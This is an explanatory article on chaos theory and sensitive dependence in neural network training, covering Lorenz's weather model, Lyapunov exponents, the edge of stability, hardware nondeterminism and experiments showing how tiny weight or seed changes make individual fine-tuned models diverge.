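# Sensitive dependence on initial conditions in model training, and the unpredictability of individual fine-tuned models

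## What do sensitive dependence and fine-tuning mean?

A system has sensitive dependence on initial conditions when arbitrarily close starting states end up far apart. This is the best-known feature of chaos, and the reason nobody can forecast the weather months ahead. Researchers have asked whether neural network training has the same property. A developer who trains a language model twice on the same data, with a different random seed each time, can get two models with nearly the same average score that still answer some questions differently. The developer usually puts only one of them into use. If training is chaotic like the weather, testing that model may reveal rather little about the next one from the same procedure, and each improvement in control over the starting conditions will help only a little. If the differences have another source, reducing them will require other methods.

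### Lorenz and the rounded numbers

Around 1960 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, was simulating weather with a simplified model of twelve equations on an early computer, a Royal McBee LGP-30. He wanted to see one stretch of the simulated weather again in more detail, so he restarted the simulation partway through by typing in a line of numbers from an earlier printout. After about two months of simulated time, the new weather looked nothing like the weather in the original run.

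Lorenz suspected a weak vacuum tube. The real cause was the printout, which gave three decimal places where the memory held six. In the example that the American Physical Society (APS) gives, Lorenz typed .506 for a stored value of .506127. Motter and Campbell (2013), in *Chaos at fifty*, reprint Lorenz's own account: the new values at first repeated the old ones, then differed in the last decimal place, then in the one before it. The differences doubled about every four simulated days, and all resemblance was gone some time in the second month. The figures fit together. A gap of 0.000127 must double about thirteen times to reach 1, which takes 52 days. (The date is less certain. APS puts the episode in the winter of 1961, but Motter and Campbell have Lorenz mentioning the effect at a Tokyo symposium in 1960.)

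Nothing in the simulation was random. The same starting numbers would have produced the same weather every time, which is what "deterministic" means.

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, gave a mathematical account of the accident. A system's state is the values of all its variables at one moment, and a trajectory is the path of states it passes through. Lorenz considered systems whose trajectories stay within a bounded region. If a trajectory keeps returning arbitrarily close to states it has already visited, and is stable, meaning that close neighbours stay close, then after each return it must closely follow its own earlier path, and the system more or less repeats itself. So a trajectory that keeps returning in this way but never repeats cannot be stable. Lorenz then found unstable, non-repeating trajectories in a model of convection with only three equations.

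An attractor is a set of states that trajectories approach and then stay on. For a pendulum with friction, it is a single state, hanging at rest. For the three equations of 1963, it is a bounded, double-lobed shape on which trajectories never repeat. A basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to the same end state or attractor, and a system can have several basins. Motter and Campbell describe a strongly damped pendulum under a periodic push, which ends up rotating either clockwise or counterclockwise. Both end states are regular, but the boundary between their basins is a fractal, and a pendulum that starts near it moves chaotically for a while before it settles. Training may have more in common with this pendulum than with the weather, since developers want a training run to settle.

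### The growth law and the prediction horizon

While the gap between two trajectories is small, its growth in a chaotic system follows, on average,

d(t) = d(0) · exp(λt),

where d(0) is the gap at the start, d(t) the gap after time t, and λ the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. Lorenz's doubling every four days corresponds to λ = ln 2 / 4, or about 0.17 per day. With a negative λ the trajectories approach each other. At zero they may still drift apart, but more slowly than exponentially.

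The gap cannot become larger than the attractor, so exponential growth ends once the two states are about as different as two states picked at random. λ is also an average, and Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, points out that some starting states of Lorenz's model are much more predictable than others. Weather services therefore run many forecasts, typically 50, from slightly different starting states, and treat a wide spread as a warning that the forecast is uncertain.

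Exponential separation is also not enough for chaos. Two savings accounts at the same interest rate drift apart exponentially, but both are easy to predict. *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD* (Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf, 2022) cites a formal definition that requires two conditions besides sensitive dependence. Trajectories must mix through the whole set of states, and repeating trajectories must lie arbitrarily close to every state. The paper notes that a more rigorous version also requires boundedness, which rules out the savings accounts. For training, it keeps only the sensitivity condition, as other work on neural networks often does, so "chaotic" has a weaker meaning in this work than in mathematics.

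The growth law gives a prediction horizon, the time T until an initial error reaches the largest error that a forecaster will tolerate. Setting d(T) equal to the tolerance and solving for T gives

T = (1/λ) · ln(tolerance / initial error).

If λ is 0.1 per step and the tolerance is 1, an initial error of 10⁻⁷ gives a horizon of T = 10 × ln(10⁷), or about 161 steps. Making the initial error ten million times smaller, 10⁻¹⁴, only doubles the horizon to about 322 steps, because each additional correct digit adds about 23 steps. Halving λ would also double the horizon.

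In Lorenz's 1963 model, a smaller initial error always allows a longer forecast. Lorenz argued in 1969 that real turbulent flow may be harder to predict, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms, so each refinement of the grid extends the forecast by less than the one before. In Palmer's illustration, the gains are 7 days, then 3½, then 1¾, and the total never passes 14 days however fine the grid. "Butterfly effect" can mean either kind of limit, and writers on neural networks generally mean the milder one, as in the 1963 model.

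### Training and fine-tuning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. OPEN-1B, a small language model that Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues trained in the open (*OPEN-1B*, 2026), has 1.61 billion of them. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training data. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that came next in the text.

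At each step the training program takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a little the other way:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · ∇L(θ(t); B(t)).

Here θ is the list of all weights, L is the loss, B(t) is the batch at step t, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. As an example, take a single weight w, a loss of (w − 3)², and η = 0.1. If w starts at 1, the gradient is −4, so the first step moves w to 1.4, and later steps bring it closer to 3. A second run that starts at 1.1 also approaches 3, and each step shrinks the gap between the two runs by a fifth. Gradient steps on a simple bowl therefore have a negative exponent, so any sensitivity has to come from loss surfaces with a more complicated shape.

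Pretraining trains a model from random weights on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, for example to make it follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or answer a company's customers. A recipe is everything about the training procedure except its random choices: the data, architecture, optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and settings. A run is one execution of a recipe, and a repeat run is another execution of the same recipe. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point during training. Donaghy and colleagues released a checkpoint for every 100 steps of pretraining, but the model that customers use is a single checkpoint.

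The random choices come from a seed, the number that starts the formula a computer uses to generate random-looking numbers. In pretraining, the seed usually fixes the starting weights and the data order. For OPEN-1B, it determines, among other things, which source (web pages, code, mathematics) supplies the next document and the order of documents within each source. In fine-tuning, the starting weights come from a checkpoint, so repeat runs normally share them. The seed then mainly affects the order of the examples. It also determines the starting values of any newly added weights and, in some recipes, which parts of the network the program switches off at random during a step.

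*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) describes training as repeatedly applying one function that takes the current weights and returns new ones. The state is the full list of weights, and the trajectory is their path from the first step to the last. If an experimenter holds every random choice fixed, the result depends only on the starting weights, so a small change to those weights tests for sensitive dependence in the strict sense. A new seed for the data order leaves the starting weights unchanged but disturbs the trajectory at every step. Two models that differ after such a change may have diverged because training amplifies small gaps or because the disturbances were large. Kwok and colleagues designed their experiments to distinguish these two causes.

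*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) points out that training also differs from Lorenz's equations because its rule changes during the run, as new batches arrive and the learning rate follows a schedule. A run also stops after a set number of steps, while the Lyapunov exponent is a limit over infinite time. Researchers therefore measure a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which is the same rate over a fixed number of steps.

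### Why a fixed seed does not fix the result

Two runs with the same recipe and the same seed often produce different weights on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most training, because computers round, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right by rounding 100.4 to 100, twice, and ends at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real hardware keeps more digits but has the same problem. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸, which comes out as 0 in the common single-precision format, while 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 10⁻⁶ comes out as 10⁻⁶.

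A gradient is a sum of many terms, which a GPU splits across hundreds of units working in parallel. In the fast default method, each unit adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition varies from run to run, and this changes the last digits of the gradient. Qiang and colleagues trace the variation in language-model training to this step in attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. Fixing the order removes the variation, but in one widely used implementation this can reduce the speed of the gradient computation for attention by up to 37.9%. PyTorch, the software library behind much of this work, also offers deterministic settings, but its documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026) warns that results may differ between platforms and software versions even with identical seeds.

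Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, measured the effect of the order of addition alone. They trained a small network 1,000 times to sort 2,708 scientific publications into seven classes, with identical inputs and only one non-deterministic operation. All 1,000 runs ended with different weights but similar loss, and their outputs differed from those of a deterministic run by only about four parts in a million on average. The experiment shows that rounding introduces a tiny difference in every run, but not that training amplifies it. A short run of a small network is a weak test of amplification.

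Training is harder to reproduce across different hardware. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, which means getting the same result every time on the same machine, from bitwise reproducibility, which means getting exactly the same result on any machine. A CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each turn the same seed into a different sequence of random numbers, and the differences go far beyond the last digit. Donaghy and colleagues avoided this by computing each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, and they made all hardware add numbers in the same order. Without such measures, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), training on two types of GPU can produce models with similar accuracy but very different predictions. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break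 on Different Jailbreaks*, also saw language models diverge when they repeated pretraining from the same seed.

### Layers, training steps and generated tokens

Small differences can grow in three places in a language model, which Farid calls its "three clocks". The first is depth. The network passes its input through a stack of between 6 and about 100 layers, and a slight change in the input can grow or shrink from layer to layer while the weights stay fixed. The second is generation. The model produces one token at a time and takes each back in as input, so one different token changes the context for all later ones. According to *CoRun* (2026), the generated text can differ even when the user fixes the seed and all the settings. The third is training, where the weights themselves change.

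Here, the unpredictability of individual fine-tuned models refers to the growth of small differences over training steps. This is harder to measure because differences can also grow across layers and across generated tokens. Every training step and every generated token runs the whole stack of layers, and one unchanged checkpoint can answer the same prompt in two ways, so different answers from two fine-tuned models don't prove that their training diverged.

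### Chaos and the other explanations

The central question is whether repeat runs differ because training amplifies small differences, as Lorenz's equations do, or for a more ordinary reason. Three other explanations are plausible.

Training may have several possible end states. For example, a single weight with the loss (w² − 1)² has two equally good minima, at −1 and +1. With η = 0.05, runs that start at −0.001 and +0.001 finish at opposite minima. The gap between them grows by about a fifth per step at first, and eventually goes from 0.002 to 2. For a few dozen steps this looks like chaos, with a finite-time exponent of about 0.18. But the outcome can be predicted from the sign of the starting weight, and runs that start at 0.001 and 0.002 end at the same minimum. A small change in the starting weight affects the outcome only near the boundary at zero. In a real network, the boundaries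 between end states could be far more tangled, as they are for the driven pendulum.

Ordinary statistical noise could also explain a gap between two runs. If each step adds an independent random push to the gap and nothing amplifies it, the gap grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so a million pushes add up to about a thousand times the size of one. Exponential growth at λ = 0.1 exceeds a factor of a thousand within 70 steps. Measurement also adds noise. If a tester draws 200 fresh prompts for each of two identical models that refuse 10% of requests, the two measured rates will typically differ by two or three percentage points.

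The data may also leave the behaviour undetermined. Suppose the loss depends on two weights only through their sum, as in (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Gradient steps change both weights equally and leave the difference between them unchanged. A run from (0.2, 0) ends at (0.6, 0.4), and one from (0, 0.2) ends at (0.4, 0.6). Both fit the data perfectly, and the runs end no further apart than they started, but the two models will disagree on any input where the difference between the weights matters. Similarly, fine-tuning data about refunds may not determine how the model should answer a medical question. Adding a few medical examples might settle that, but more precise arithmetic would not.

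More than one of these can be true of the same run, and an experimenter cannot tell them apart from a single pair of models that disagree. The experimenter has to vary the size of the initial difference and track the gap between the models through training.

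## When is neural network training chaotic in the mathematical sense?

Two runs that start from slightly different weights and see the same batches can move apart only if the training steps themselves enlarge the gap. Written as a map from weights to weights, one step of gradient descent is

F(θ) = θ − η · ∇L(θ).

Suppose a second run starts at θ + δ, where δ is tiny. Its gradient differs from the first run's gradient by about Hδ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the loss surface curves in every direction. Subtracting one update from the other gives

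δ(t+1) = (I − ηH) · δ(t),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. The matrix J = I − ηH is the Jacobian of the step.

For a single weight, H is a number, the curvature a, and each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηa. If η = 0.1, a curvature of 5 gives a factor of 0.5, so the error halves. A curvature of 25 gives −1.5, so the error grows by half and changes sign, because the step overshoots the valley floor and lands higher on the opposite wall. The threshold is a curvature of 2/η, here 20, where the factor is −1. Errors also grow on a hilltop, where the curvature is negative. A curvature of −2, for example, gives a factor of 1.2. A lower learning rate stops the overshooting but only slows the growth on the hilltop. With many weights, H has many independent directions (its eigenvectors), each with its own curvature (its eigenvalue), and within one step each direction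 behaves like a single weight.

Over K steps the Jacobians multiply, and the finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the average growth per step of the result:

λ(K) = (1/K) · ln( |J(K−1) ··· J(1) · J(0) · δ(0)| / |δ(0)| ).

Expansion in individual steps is not enough for a positive exponent. A run that alternates between curvatures of 25 and 5 expands errors on every other step, but multiplies them by 0.75 every two steps, so its exponent is −0.14. In several dimensions, errors can shrink overall even if every step expands them in some direction. For example, if one step multiplies errors in the first direction by 1.5 and halves those in the second, and the next step does the reverse, errors in both directions shrink over the two steps.

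For a model the size of OPEN-1B, H would have more than 10¹⁸ entries. A program can still multiply J by one vector without storing J, record how much the vector grew, rescale it and repeat. Optimisers complicate this. AdamW, the usual one for language models, keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, so the state is larger than the list of weights. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) defines finite-time exponents for this larger state, but notes that computing the largest exponent exactly is infeasible for large language models. A random starting vector measures typical growth instead. (The exponents that Farid measured in small public language models describe growth across layers instead.)

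### Why the textbook definition fits training badly

A finite-time exponent can be positive simply because training stopped before the run settled. Sharafi, Martin and Hallerberg (2024), in *On the weight dynamics of learning networks*, trained a network with nine adjustable numbers from thousands of random starts. They call a run chaotic if its leading exponent, averaged over the whole run, is positive, which was true of 33% of runs with one common activation function and 62% with another. But their learning rate was only 0.00003, so 733,333 steps cover just 22 units of time in the continuous equations that the steps approximate. Over so short a time, a run that slowly leaves a hilltop on the loss surface can also have a positive average, so this is weak evidence of chaos.

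Learning rates also usually fall during a run. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) describes a schedule for OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, in which the learning rate falls towards a tenth of its peak during pretraining and then to zero in the next stage. As η approaches zero, J approaches the identity, unless the curvature rises enough to compensate. If training continued forever at a learning rate of zero, the exponent would be zero, whatever had happened earlier. The factor by which the whole run multiplies a small error is therefore more useful than the exponent. In a direction with curvature −2, a thousand steps at η = 0.001 multiply the error by 7.4. If η falls in a straight line from 0.001 to zero over the same thousand steps, the factor is 2.7.

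The third problem is that a run that settles at a minimum has no positive Lyapunov exponent there. A minimum has no directions of negative curvature, and if any curvature exceeded 2/η, the slightest displacement would grow and the run would leave. So errors shrink, or keep their size in flat directions, such as the difference between the two weights in the earlier example with the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Much the same is true with random batches. According to a theorem in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), a typical global minimum is locally stable under training with random batches if its Lyapunov exponent is negative, and unstable if the exponent is positive. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) has a similar theorem for a probabilistic notion of stability.

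### Different outcomes without chaos

A run can therefore end with a negative exponent even though a tiny change at the start would have sent it somewhere else. The equation

dx/dt = x − x³

describes gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the loss x⁴/4 − x²/2. Apart from a constant, this is a quarter of the earlier loss (w² − 1)², and starts at 0.001 and −0.001 again run down opposite sides of the hilltop at 0, into the valleys at +1 and −1.

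A small error in x grows at the rate 1 − 3x², which is +1 on the hilltop and −2 in either valley. Along the path from 0.001, the average rate is still +0.85 after 6.9 units of time, when x has reached 0.71. The average drops to zero at about 10.4 units, is −1.8 at 100 and approaches −2 in the long run. The exponent is negative even though the two runs stay in opposite valleys, because it describes neighbours that are arbitrarily close. Sufficiently close neighbours of 0.001 all lie on the same side of zero and end in the same valley.

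Gradient descent with infinitely small steps and a fixed loss cannot be chaotic on any loss surface. The loss falls whenever the weights move, so the weights cannot keep returning close to values they have left, the way trajectories in Lorenz's system do. Chaos requires steps large enough to sometimes raise the loss, or a loss that changes from batch to batch.

Large steps are enough even for this loss. In an appendix, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, give the weight steps of finite size:

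w(t+1) = w(t) − η · (w(t)³ − w(t)).

The curvature in each valley is 2, so the valleys are stable while η is below 1. Raising η above 1 on the same loss surface makes the weight jump back and forth around a valley, first in a cycle of two steps, then of four, then of eight. Beyond about 1.3 the motion becomes chaotic, with some regular windows in between. The case η = 2 has an exact solution. If we write the weight as √2 · sin φ, which covers every value between −√2 and √2, the next weight is √2 · sin 3φ. Each step triples the angle and any error in it, so the exponent is ln 3, or about 1.1, and an error of one part in a million ruins a forecast within about 13 steps. Training at η = 2 meets the full definition of chaos, not only the condition of sensitive dependence.

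### A new data order is a series of pushes

So far both runs have seen the same batches. Fine-tuning runs with different seeds usually do the opposite: they share their starting weights and see different batches. Let the first run use batch B(t) at step t and the second use B′(t). The gap between them then follows

error(t+1) = J(t) · error(t) − η · r(t),

where r(t) is the difference between the gradients of the two batches at the same weights. The error is zero at the start, and r(t) adds a small push whenever the batches differ. Later Jacobians then enlarge or shrink each push. Rounding differences enter in the same way, as much smaller pushes. Sharafi and colleagues similarly describe training data as external perturbations that drive the weights.

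The pushes alone can keep two runs apart. With η = 0.1 and r randomly +1 or −1 at each step, the gap levels off at a typical size of about 0.12 if J is 0.5. If J is 1, the pushes accumulate without being amplified, and the gap is typically about 10 after 10,000 steps. If J is 1.5, a single push of 0.1 grows to more than 300 in 20 steps. Only J = 1.5 gives a positive Lyapunov exponent. When J is 0.5, two runs with different starting weights would converge if they used the same batches, but with different batches they would never converge, even from the same starting weights.

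*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a random dynamical system, in which the sequence of batches is an input separate from the starting state. Sensitive dependence then means that two nearby sets of weights move apart under the same sequence of batches.

The size of the pushes depends on what changed. Replacing one training example gives a push only when that example comes up, perhaps once per pass through the data. Reordering changes nearly every batch, but many of the pushes cancel. If two consecutive batches swap places, the first step pushes the weights by −ηr and the second pushes them back by nearly +ηr. If the batches have the same curvature H, what remains is η²Hr. With a curvature of 5, that is half of the original push at η = 0.1 and 1/200 of it at η = 0.001. This calculation is for plain gradient descent, and AdamW's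 running averages make the cancellation less exact.

### The edge of stability

Whether J expands thus depends largely on how the curvature compares with 2/η. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step instead of random batches. They found that the sharpness, which is the largest curvature in any direction, tended to rise until it reached 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value.

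In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images at η = 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. Once the sharpness crossed 200, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction with growing swings, as expected from the factor 1 − ηa. The loss spiked after about 215 steps, but training did not diverge, and over longer periods the loss kept falling. They call this regime the edge of stability. When they lowered the learning rate in the middle of a run, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new, higher threshold. So a lower learning rate does not automatically bring J closer to the identity. Some learning rates are low enough to avoid the edge altogether, but they make training much slower.

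At the threshold the factor is −1, which gives neither growth nor decay, so a network at the edge of stability is on the border of sensitive dependence in at least one direction. The swings stop growing because the real loss surface is not a simple bowl. The network need not be chaotic, since the average of ln|1 − ηa| over time can be positive or negative. Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023), in *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, studied a two-layer linear network with a single training example. As they raised the learning rate, the network's behaviour at the edge went through the same period doubling as the cubic map above, and then became chaotic.

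Language models can also train at the edge of stability. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with a quadratic surface of the same local shape, simulated training on it at several learning rates, and recorded which rates made the weights explode. At many checkpoints the weights began to explode at a rate very close to the one actually in use, which puts these runs at the edge. Runs were not at the edge when the learning rate had fallen far enough or the batches were small.

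Cai and colleagues also found negative curvature throughout pretraining, which makes training on the quadratic surface unstable at every learning rate. After the first phase of training, the negative curvature was at most a tenth the size of the largest positive curvature. For plain gradient descent with a sharpness of 2/η, an error can therefore grow by at most 20% per step. Real training still remained stable, so the local growth of errors on the frozen quadratic surface did not carry over to the run as a whole.

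The threshold depends on the optimiser. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues derive a formula for Adam, on which AdamW is based, that puts the threshold at about 38/η at a common momentum setting, measured in coordinates that Adam rescales. They found that a related measure of curvature kept rising through most of the training of OLMo-2 7B, but this does not establish that the model reached the edge of stability. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that under Muon, a newer optimiser, a generalised sharpness still levels off in models of up to a billion weights, although other parts of the classical picture do not carry over.

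### Where researchers have found chaos

The strongest direct evidence of chaos in trained networks comes from very high learning rates. Jiménez-González and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units on 60,000 handwritten digits, using all the data at every step and a constant learning rate. They made copies of each set of starting weights, changed every weight by up to 10⁻⁸, and tracked the distance between the copies. At a learning rate of 10, the distance grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then levelled off. The average exponent over 50 starts was 0.68, so the distance roughly doubled at every step during the exponential growth.

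Jiménez-González and colleagues found no such growth at low learning rates. It appeared at rates between about 1 and 10, whereas *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) treats 0.01 as a conventional value for a similar kind of network. The effect of a learning rate depends on the curvature of the loss, so these numbers do not transfer directly to other networks. The chaos lasted only for the first few dozen steps, and the networks could still learn afterwards. They reached 90% accuracy soonest at a learning rate of about 7.5, close to where nearly all starting points had become sensitive. Other small networks, including convolutional ones, showed the same pattern. These experiments differ greatly from fine-tuning a language model, which starts from trained weights and uses small batches and a low, falling learning rate. Jiménez-González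 and colleagues leave random batches and learning-rate schedules to future work.

Fine ripples in the loss can have a similar effect. *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent* (2020) considers a smooth loss with added ripples of size ε and finds a Lyapunov exponent of about m + ln(η/ε), where m is a constant and η is the learning rate. Chaos therefore requires a learning rate that is large compared with the ripples.

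Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, have proofs, for a much simpler problem. The task is to find two vectors u and v whose product uᵀv equals a given number y, with the loss (uᵀv − y)²/2. Infinitely many pairs solve it. Liang and Montúfar derive the exact critical step size, above which gradient descent fails to reach any solution from a given start:

η* = min{ 1/|y| , 8 / (S + √(S² − 16y(uᵀv − y))) }, with S = |u|² + |v|².

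The formula holds for almost all starting points. Near the critical step size, arbitrarily small changes to the starting point can lead to solutions of any possible size, or to a saddle point that is not a solution. The topological entropy, a standard measure of complexity, is at least log 3, which corresponds to the number of distinguishable trajectories at least tripling with every step.

A special case shows how this works. Let y = 1 and let u and v be single numbers that start out equal. They then stay equal, and each follows the cubic map w − η(w³ − w) from above. For a start at 2 the formula gives η* = 2/3. Now keep η at 2/3, which is well below the value of about 1.3 where the map itself turns chaotic, and start slightly below 2:

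| Starting weight | Final weight |
|---|---|
| 1.98 | +1 |
| 1.99 | −1 |
| 1.999 | +1 |
| 1.9999 | −1 |

Each run settles, so its long-run exponent is negative. But near 2, every step multiplies the distance from 2 by about six and flips the sign of the weight, and the final sign depends on where the run leaves this region. With small steps, the sign of the starting weight was enough to predict the outcome, but here prediction requires more and more digits of the starting weight as it approaches 2. Away from the boundary, the outcome is easy to predict. Liang and Montúfar also prove that a common penalty on large weights makes the boundary between success and failure fractal, and that sufficiently small steps lead almost every start to the nearest solution.

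Liang and Montúfar then trained a three-layer network on two classes of small photographs, again using the full data at every step. Over a range of learning rates η, the final sharpness stayed close to 2/η and changed smoothly with η. At higher learning rates, it varied unpredictably across almost all values below 2/η. They call the first range the edge-of-stability regime and the second the chaotic regime.

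Tuci and colleagues, by contrast, argue that training at the edge of stability is already chaotic. They measure expansion by taking the largest stretch that a single step produces anywhere on the attractor and averaging it over the random batches. The true Lyapunov exponent cannot exceed this average, but it can be much lower, and even negative, because stretches in different directions or at different times may cancel. Any negative curvature can also make the measure positive. Liang and Montúfar's evidence is more convincing on this point because they checked directly whether outcomes were sensitive, though they tested only one small network, trained without random batches.

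Among the evidence for chaos, the experiments by Tuci and colleagues are the most relevant to language models because they include GPT-2, with 124 million weights, trained from scratch with several optimisers, including AdamW. But Tuci and colleagues tested whether a measure of the attractor's dimension predicts the gap between training and test performance, not whether two nearly identical copies of GPT-2 diverge. The theory also assumes that training has settled onto an attractor, and a short fine-tuning run with a falling learning rate may never reach one.

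### What this implies for fine-tuning

None of these works measures a Lyapunov exponent during the fine-tuning of a large language model. The conditions of fine-tuning mostly make chaos from overshooting less likely. Cai and colleagues found that small batches and a sufficiently reduced learning rate move pretraining away from the edge, and fine-tuning commonly uses both. When Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 checkpoint further on a mixture of mathematics and general text, a learning rate of about 0.00003 gave the best balance between the two. At such a rate, J is close to the identity except in directions of very high curvature.

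Negative curvature could still amplify differences at a low learning rate, but more slowly. The amount of growth depends on the sum of the learning rates over the run. A thousand steps that fall from 0.00001 to zero add up to 0.005, so in plain gradient descent an error would grow a thousandfold only in a direction whose curvature stayed near −1,400. AdamW rescales the weights, so this figure means little until someone measures the curvature in the rescaled coordinates during fine-tuning.

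If J stays close to the identity, the gap between two fine-tuning runs should mostly reflect the accumulated effect of their different batches, and it should grow much more slowly than an exponential. This would fit Kwok and colleagues' observation that the distance between runs did not grow exponentially when they deliberately perturbed training.

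## How far do tiny changes to weights grow during training?

To test whether training is sensitive to tiny changes in weights, an experimenter can copy a network partway through a run, change one copy very slightly, and train both on the same batches. Earlier experiments trained the copies on different batches instead, which is a broader test.

### An unstable phase at the start of training

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained image classifiers up to a chosen step, made two copies of each, and finished training the copies with the data in different orders. They then tested networks at points on the straight line between the two final sets of weights. If the error rises along this line, the copies have ended in separate low-error regions. Most later experiments measure loss instead of error, and the largest rise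 in loss along the line is called the loss barrier. A barrier near zero means the two sets of weights are in the same low-loss region.

When the copies separated at the random starting weights, the error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest. This barrier disappeared if the copies trained together for long enough before separating. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, that took 2,000 of 63,000 training steps, or about 3%. For the larger ResNet-50, trained on a larger set of photographs, it took about 20%. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) found a similar transition after two or three of 200 passes through the data, and called the period before it chaotic. But the copies saw different batches until the end of training, so large pushes from those batches could explain their divergence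 as well as the amplification of tiny changes could.

Summers and Dinneen (2021) used a far smaller disturbance in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, then trained it again after changing only the last binary digit of one starting weight. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. After three passes through the data, one pair of networks differed in accuracy by ten percentage points, although both finished at about 90%.

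Summers and Dinneen repeated this 100 times with different weights. On average, two of the final models disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, a share called churn. Churn was 10.7% when all the random choices varied, including every starting weight, so changing one digit of one weight had almost the same effect. The result was similar for a small language model, with churn of 17.7% for the single-weight change and 17.4% for all random choices together. The effect was weaker on handwritten digits, where the network was 99% accurate and the corresponding figures were 0.30% and 0.56%.

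In a network with no hidden layer, the one-digit change altered no test predictions. The loss surface of such a network is convex, so it has no separate valleys. Adding a single hidden layer produced the instability.

In another experiment, Summers and Dinneen kept all runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes, then let the random choices vary. The final accuracies were spread almost as widely as before. This can fit with a short unstable phase, because Frankle and Fort measured barriers, and copies that share a low-loss region can still give different answers.

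### One changed weight

Kwok and colleagues combined the two designs. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the starting weights, which can be random or come from a pretrained checkpoint.
2. Train the network for t steps.
3. Make two copies and add a small change, of size σ, to the weights of one.
4. Train both copies to the end with the same batches, the same random alterations to the training images, and deterministic arithmetic.
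5. Measure how much the two final networks differ.

Without the change in step 3, the copies ended exactly identical, so any difference at the end comes from the nudge.

The experiments used two kinds of perturbation. A batch perturbation moves the weights along the gradient of a randomly drawn batch, like one extra training step whose length the experimenter sets. A Gaussian perturbation adds an independent random number to each weight, on the scale of that layer's random starting weights. In both cases, σ is the size of the perturbation relative to the size of the starting weights, so σ = 0.01 means a change of about 1%.

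They also measured the final difference in four ways. The first is the distance in weight space, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two lists of weights. The second is the loss barrier. The third is the loss barrier after an algorithm has reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's outputs, so a barrier can appear between networks that compute the same function. The fourth is an angle that compares the two networks' internal representations of the same 1,000 inputs, from zero for equivalent representations to 90 degrees for unrelated ones.

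Kwok and colleagues first trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At the random starting weights, changing a single weight reliably produced a barrier, even though the change was well below the rounding noise of ordinary hardware. After only 125 steps, or 0.5% of training, the same changes had much less effect. Halfway through, only changes of about 10% still produced a barrier.

At the start, both kinds of nudge led to high barriers, so the sensitivity did not depend on a special direction. Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers, and pairs with higher barriers also had less similar internal representations. The copies had therefore probably learned different functions, although a better reordering algorithm might find matches that this one missed. Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start made training more stable, as did a wider and shallower network. Together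 they helped more, but did not remove the barriers at the starting weights. (On larger batches, the main text and the appendix of the paper contradict each other.)

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, ran a similar experiment with a nudge of size 10⁻⁷, but compared the copies throughout training as well as at the end. For VGG-16, another image classifier, nudges before about step 2,500 led to high churn and a substantial loss barrier, which appeared only after that step. Later nudges had much less effect. The weights also changed direction at about step 2,500. For ResNet-20, the turning point was between steps 100 and 500, which fits the 125 steps of Kwok and colleagues.

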